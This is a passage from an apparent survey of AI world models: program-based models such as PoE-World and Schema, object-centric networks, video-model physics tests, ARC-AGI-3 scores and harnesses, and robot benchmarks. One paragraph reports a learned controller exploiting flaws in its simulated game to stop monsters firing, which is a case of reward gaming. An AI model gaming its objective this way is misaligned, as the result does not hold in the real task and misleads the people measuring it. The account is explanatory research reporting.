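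p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Each p is one program's probability for an outcome, and each θ is a weight fitted to the recorded play. A program that has nothing to do with an outcome gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result. The system deletes programs with very low weights.

Suppose a player presses left while standing against a wall. A program for the left key, with weight 1, assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to velocities of −2, 0 and 2. A program for walls, with weight 2, assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results for each velocity gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. These sum to 0.073, so the probability that the player stays still is 0.064 / 0.073, or 88%. The program for the left key doesn't need a rule about walls, and either program can change without the other.

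Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. They also made a new version of each game by rearranging familiar objects, and gave the system no demonstrations of these versions. The new Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the new Montezuma's Revenge had more enemies and ladders. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge means the player reached the first key.

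| Method | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planning | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planning | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

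PoE-World's performance fell only slightly when the objects changed, whereas reinforcement learning lost most of its lead over the opponents, but PoE-World still lost badly at Pong. It scored 100 at Montezuma's Revenge but did not succeed reliably. In a separate count, its planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts on the original game and 4 of 9 on the rearranged one.

Those attempts also show that a system's accuracy doesn't always indicate how useful it is for planning. The system has additional rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Without them, planning on the original game succeeded only 2 times out of 9, although the share of frames predicted exactly hardly changed (30% compared with 31%). The researchers suspect that the rules keep wrong predictions close enough to reality for a long plan to work, even though they don't correct them.

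The programs receive objects rather than pixels. The researchers tested only two games because they had to repair the object detector by hand for each one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also point out that dividing knowledge into parts is a separate choice from writing it as code, since a program can lack separate parts and a neural network can have them.

### Programs tested while the agent acts

Researchers have since applied programs to harder settings. *CASSANDRA* (2026) criticises WorldCoder for assuming that the world is deterministic, and notes that nobody had tested PoE-World in complex worlds with a lot of randomness. CASSANDRA uses a language model to work out which variables cause which. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a language model proposes the form of a physical law and numerical optimisation fits the constants. The optimisation can't add a term that the proposed law lacks, such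 as one for friction. The method still struggles when objects touch and push one another, where a single call to the language model isn't enough.

Written rules also let a computer search ahead. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a simulator of Connect Four that got every recorded move right. A standard search program using the simulator beat the same language model 29–1. The language model had evidently learned the rules well enough to write them down, so a failure to learn them can't explain why it played so badly.

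*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the process to the language model, which chooses what to try, how to describe the state and when to rewrite its program. The surrounding software checks the program against everything the agent has seen, compares each prediction with what happens and stops a plan at the first mismatch. The researchers tested the system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. The score measures how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs, with 100% set by first-time human players. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% for the same model in its ordinary coding software.

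The ordinary software could also run code, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a written model. In a better comparison, the researchers changed one part of Schema at a time on the ten longest games, using a weaker language model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past observations | 62.3% |
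| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

The program clearly helped, but the agent with the lowest score had a program and didn't check it while acting. In one game, that agent assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. An explicit model can be wrong, so its advantage depends partly on its being checked against the world. The search also helped. In one level, an agent without it took 233 actions to finish, even with a program that had passed all 252 checks, while the full system took 65.

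Schema also reused rules over long periods. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra learned how sliding on ice works after about 2,600 actions. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze. By then the software had condensed the agent's record of the conversation at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. The agent added the new room's layout, found a 38-step route by searching, and completed it without a wrong prediction. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept notes in prose had 6,133.

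These games show the agent a small grid of coloured squares or a well-defined puzzle. Extracting the state from a camera image is much harder, and most of these programs rely on another component to do it.

### Networks with a place for each object

The designer of an object-based network specifies only that a scene consists of separate objects that follow the same rules. During training, the network learns to find the objects and learns the rules.

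*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with several "slots", which are lists of numbers that start out random. The network represents each location in an image as a list of features and scores how well each slot matches it. It then turns the scores for each location into shares that add up to one. If three slots score 3, 1 and 0 for a location, their shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Each slot is updated using the locations where it has large shares, and the process repeats a few times. Because a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, the slots tend to settle on different objects, even though the objects aren't labelled. A network trained on scenes with up to six simple shapes could also separate the shapes in scenes with up to ten.

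A second network can then predict how the objects move. In the design that Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, the prediction has the form

next state of object i = f(object i, sum of g(object i, object j) over all other objects j)

The function g describes how one object affects another, and f combines the effects. Both are learned networks, but the model uses the same g for every pair of objects and the same f for every object, so what it learns from one collision applies to others. Battaglia and colleagues trained such a network on systems of six bodies attracting one another, and it could also simulate systems of three and twelve.

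This resembles PoE-World's use of small programs, except that here nobody can read the rules. Tang, Key and Ellis acknowledge that object-based networks generalise well to new combinations and can learn from raw images, which WorldCoder can't. But they think such networks need more data and transfer less well to new environments.

The fixed slots can also be a poor fit for a scene. Early versions worked on simple computer-generated images but had trouble with photographs, where a patterned shirt may look like several objects. Later versions did better by building on features from networks trained on large collections of photographs. It also isn't always clear what should count as one object. When someone pours water from a jug into two glasses, the water could count as one object or several, and a designer who fixes the number of slots has to guess in advance.

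### Simulators learned from experience

Many researchers build in even less. They train one network to predict what will happen and let another component use the predictions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write such a model as

p(next state, next observation, reward | state, action)

The state here is whatever the network has learned to keep. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict observations, such as the next video frame, from those that predict only a compressed internal state.

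David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with an agent that had three learned parts. One compressed each image into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list, and a small controller chose the actions. For a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely in a game simulated from these predictions, then moved it to the real one. At first, the controller exploited flaws in the simulation by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. With nearly deterministic predictions, it survived for 2,086 steps in the simulated game but only 193 in the real one. When the researchers made the predictions more random, the controller could no longer rely on such flaws, and it survived for 918 steps in the simulated game and 1,092 in the real one.

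Later systems extended this approach in several directions:

- The Dreamer systems learn behaviour from imagined sequences of compressed states. A 2023 version used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.
- MuZero, from DeepMind, predicts only what it needs for planning, such as rewards and good moves, and doesn't try to reconstruct the board or the screen.
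- Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a description of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. After training on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen.
- DeepMind's Genie models generate the next frames of a video in response to a user's actions, which turns the video into a world that someone can explore.

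Each of these systems has a separate component for prediction, so its world model is explicit, meaning that a designer decided where it goes. But that doesn't make the model compositional. If a network compresses a picture of a room with a key and a lamp into 32 numbers, its representations of the two objects may be entangled. The network may still learn to represent objects separately, but researchers would have to show this with probes and interventions, as they do for language models.

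Neural world models can make very basic errors. According to Piriyakulkij and colleagues, Diamond, a neural model of a video game, sometimes predicts that the player will walk through walls or teleport, even after almost 100 hours of observations.

### Whether video models learn laws of motion

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated physics to find out whether more data and larger models would remove such errors. The videos showed simple shapes moving at constant speed, colliding or falling. The researchers gave each model the first few frames of a video, had it generate the rest, and measured how far the speeds of the shapes differed from the correct ones.

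The models were almost perfect on speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, and they improved with more data. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed them.

To test new combinations, they used scenes with a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible selections. They kept ten of these out of training. When models trained on only six of the other 60, people judged 67% of the videos of new selections to be physically wrong. When models trained on all 60, this fell to 10%. The variety of combinations in training mattered here much as it did in the artificial tasks of Redhardt and colleagues.

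Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a law. In one experiment, models trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Limited data doesn't explain this, because the opening frames given to the model already showed which way the ball was going. The models gave priority to colour, followed by size, speed and shape, which is nearly the reverse of how a physicist would rank them. For example, if each colour had always gone with one shape in training, a model given a new pairing would keep the colour and change the shape.

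The models in these experiments were trained only on simple simulations, so a generator trained on millions of real videos might do better. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested several such generators in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* They filmed 66 events, such as a ball rolling into an obstacle or paint spreading on glass, and compared each generator's continuation with the real footage. The best generator scored about 30 on a scale where 100 means as close as two recordings of the same event. Developers have since released much stronger generators, so the scores are out of date. However, the most realistic-looking videos were not the most physically accurate, which is still a reason to measure realism and accuracy separately.

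Some researchers keep the physics in a program, separate from the video model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a world in a program, and a video model turns that state into realistic pictures. *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) uses the same design. If a player leaves a room that contains a key and later comes back, the program still has the key's position, and the video model only has to draw it there. But the video model can still draw something that contradicts the program, and the program contains only the physics that the agent wrote.

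### What to design and what to learn

Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Joshua Tenenbaum all think AI needs a world model that today's language models lack, but they would design different parts of it.

LeCun's world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In a 2022 proposal, LeCun made this model a separate module that fills in missing information about the present and predicts the results of imagined actions. The modules are designed, but their contents are learned through training. The world model predicts in a compressed space, so it doesn't need to work out how every leaf on a tree will move.

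Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs, emphasizes space more. Li writes that language models learn from text, while world models "learn the statistical structure of space and time", such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. On this view, both kinds of model learn statistics, but from different kinds of data.

Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a co-author of both papers on probabilistic programs, wants the contents of a world model to have structure. Wong and colleagues argue that infants reason about objects and people before they can speak, and that people with damage to the brain's language areas can still solve logic puzzles. They therefore want language to serve a separate system for thought. The evidence supports this separation in people, but an AI system might not need it.

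An old objection to designed structure is that it scales badly. Wong and colleagues concede that researchers have long picked out small areas of knowledge and built a special representation for each, without showing how these would add up to general knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that methods that build in human knowledge help at first, but general methods that use more computing power eventually overtake them. PoE-World's object detector, which was repaired by hand, is a small example of the manual work that concerns such critics.

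One reply is that people no longer have to build the structure by hand. A language model can write a new program for each game or sports match, so a designer supplies only the means of writing and checking it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how the language model writes the code and the code makes the predictions, so that anyone can inspect the code and replay it. Schema used the same general approach in three very different sets of games, which would have been hard to imagine with SHRDLU.

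But anyone who gives this reply must accept much of the opposing view. To write that an energy drink makes a player stronger, the language model must already have learned something about energy drinks from text. The program makes one piece of that knowledge explicit and keeps it consistent during the task. It doesn't replace the much larger body of implicit knowledge in the network, and mistakes in that knowledge can end up in the program.

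Better language models might also make separate programs unnecessary. Wong and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models both to answer their questions better without a program and to write better programs, and they don't know which effect will be larger. In early evidence from Zeng and colleagues, Schema added 34 to 41 percentage points to the score from ordinary coding software in the four configurations they tried on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5 gained almost exactly as much as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. However, the models came out within a few months of one another, and some released models now write simulators without being asked.

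## What released models can do and where they fall short

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one of the models that write their own simulators. OpenAI doesn't publish its weights or activations, so outside researchers can't probe or edit them as they did with Othello-GPT. They can only give it tasks that seem to need a model of a small world and watch what it does. The ARC-AGI-3 games are especially useful for this because players must discover the rules by playing.

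### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so players can rely only on basic expectations, for example that objects persist and can block one another.

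Later levels are hard mainly because they combine things the player learned earlier. In a made-up example, level 1 shows that a block on a plate opens a gate, and level 2 shows that a purple floor reverses the arrow keys. In level 3, the player has to push the block across a purple floor. The player needs both rules to do this, but can't reuse the moves that won the first two levels. SCAN tested this kind of recombination with the verb "jump", but here the player learned the parts only minutes before.

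The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a is the number that the AI system needed. (A cap limits the reward for beating people.) A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that completes all five with twice the human number of actions scores only 25%, although it worked out more of the game.

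The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

### From under 1% to full marks

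The table shows how scores rose during 2026. The adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer designed for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two November scores on the standard setup appear in posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
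|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

The scores from March and May are extremely low. For comparison, a system that completed only the first of five levels in every game, at human pace, would score 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why models failed. Models often identified what a single action did but didn't arrive at a correct rule for the whole game, which ARC Prize calls "True Local Effect, False World Model". They also misidentified new games as familiar ones from their training data. One would expect both failures from Mitchell's "bags of heuristics".

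But the setup caused some of the low scores. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's results because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. It found that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost more of the early evidence as a game went on. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than 42 past grids.

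When OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize first responded that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways itself and found an even larger gap, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

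### Where the model of the game is kept

The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which the testers can't read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

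| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in the harness with better memory, so it must be able to work out the rules. Most of the points it loses in the standard harness seem to come from losing track of what it has already worked out. This is still a weakness, because a person with a notepad also has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The gap between the two harnesses was about 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and still about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

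The notes often amount to a small world model. In one game, GPT-6 Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Other notes recorded the lengths of mechanisms, what each control did and a planned series of changes. The model developed this notation itself during play, and it describes an explicit state in the sense used throughout research on world models.

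A third harness allowed GPT-6 Astra to run code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Schema's designers had built a similar check into their software, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote this one itself.

Written records can also help much weaker systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the ARC-AGI-3 competition that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tested ideas about each game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design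 and training choices, so the score can't be credited to the files alone.

A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of a game. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few other public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The ARC Prize Foundation also released a look-up table program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Neither a designer's knowledge of specific games nor recorded moves can explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, because that score comes from private games and the adapted harness adds only general-purpose memory.

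### What a score shows when the network is closed

The designers kept a level only if random play would win it less than once in 10,000 attempts. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could hardly have done this in unfamiliar games without some description of the rules that it could apply to new layouts. The score doesn't show whether that description was in the network's activations, its hidden reasoning or its notes, or whether the network would represent a game correctly if it couldn't write anything down.

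Researchers could intervene on a model's notes without access to its network. They could change a note about something not visible on the screen, such as what a switch does, and see whether the model's next moves fit the altered note. If they did, the note would have the same role as the board representation in Othello-GPT. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't include this test. It describes what the notes contain, so its evidence is closer to a successful probe than to a successful edit.

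Practice on similar games could also explain part of the rise. The ARC Prize Foundation found that while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 used the test's number codes for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation infers that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. It also points out that developers can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. Outsiders can't tell from a score whether anyone has done this with ARC-AGI-3.

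The scores would still have some value after such practice, because the player has to discover each private game's rules. But they would resemble Lake and Baroni's meta-learning results, which didn't carry over to problems of a different kind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

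### Prediction, planning and changed rules

Each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game has one goal, so a player can ignore any part of the game that doesn't affect it. A good world model should be able to answer other questions too. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced a test called AutumnBench in which players first explore a small grid world with no goal at all. When they decide that they have seen enough, they face one of three tasks:

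- In the prediction task, they watch a sequence with parts hidden and choose the correct final picture from six.
- In the planning task, they have to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- In the change task, one rule of the world changes at some point, and they have to identify the first step at which this shows.

In the boxes example, the change might be that carrying a box no longer moves its contents. A player who expects the key to move with the box would notice as soon as someone looked inside, but one who had only learned which objects tend to be in which rooms would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

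Warrier and colleagues gave the 129 tasks to 517 people and to five leading models of 2025. People did better in all 43 worlds, but the comparison favours them. The human score for each task is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, meant to represent an engaged participant, while each model had only one attempt.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People often reset the world to its starting state and then repeated much the same actions, as an experimenter would to test the effect of one change. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, the overlap between actions before and after a reset was 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset button in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also held on to rules they had inferred while exploring, even after identifying later observations that contradicted them. Warrier and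 colleagues suspect that resets help people test hypotheses, but their data show only a correlation.

Much stronger models have since replaced these five. The newer models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they are far better at exploring and planning. The results provide less evidence about noticing changes, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't separately test whether a player detects that a known rule has stopped working.

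### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics tests whether a model can follow rules through a long chain of steps. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about waves. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In the same month, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

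Retrieval from memorised text can't explain the first result, because there was no proof to retrieve. But the length of these proofs is weak evidence of how reliable the models are at each step. If a model got 99% of steps right and nobody checked them, a chain of 1,000 steps would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. Lean flags a wrong step immediately, so the model can try another.

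The checker therefore prevents the kind of decline that Detkov and Thomson saw when one inference depended on another. It can only reject bad steps, so the models still had to find good ones. Formal proofs are also unusually convenient to work with, because the state is written out in full, as a list of what is known and what remains to be shown, and the rules never change. A model that does well here might still lose track of a situation it has to reconstruct from a story or a camera image.

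### Dishes, laundry and a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practises in five scenes, then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details. As in ARC-AGI-3, the model keeps only what it saved in files during practice, which here means its notes and code.

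GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. However, in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together placed five dishes in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

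These failures are hard to interpret because a robot can drop a plate even if its model correctly represents where the plate should go. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. The same knowledge of the world can therefore lead to very different scores, depending on how the model is connected to the robot.

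Laundry may also be difficult to represent. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled shirt changes shape with every touch, and no short list of facts describes it completely. Models have still made progress with it. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control real two-armed robots in 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and it unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

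It also improved at pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. The toy moves with the towel it is lying on, much as the key moves with the box it is in. The robot has to apply this rule to objects it sees only through its cameras, and the towel may slide out from under the toy.

According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot control, ahead of systems designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the best system succeeded at least four times out of five on 25% of the tasks in August 2026 and on 43% in November. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

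### Familiar patterns that override new facts

A model that relies on stored patterns should have trouble when a familiar problem changes slightly. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by rewriting school arithmetic problems. In one, they added that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted five. Adding irrelevant remarks like this lowered models' scores by up to 65%.

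Those models are long out of date, but later ones made similar mistakes in harder settings. The models that Warrier and colleagues tested in 2025 kept applying rules even when they recognized that the rules had been contradicted. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still treated unfamiliar games as familiar ones. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that it can largely avoid this mistake there, at least when it can keep its reasoning.

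Open-ended work has no win screen or proof checker to correct a model that settles for a familiar idea. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

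These faults don't show that the models lack a structured picture of the subject, since a physicist who understands mechanics may still propose only standard experiments. The comparison between models is more relevant to what benchmarks can reveal. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.
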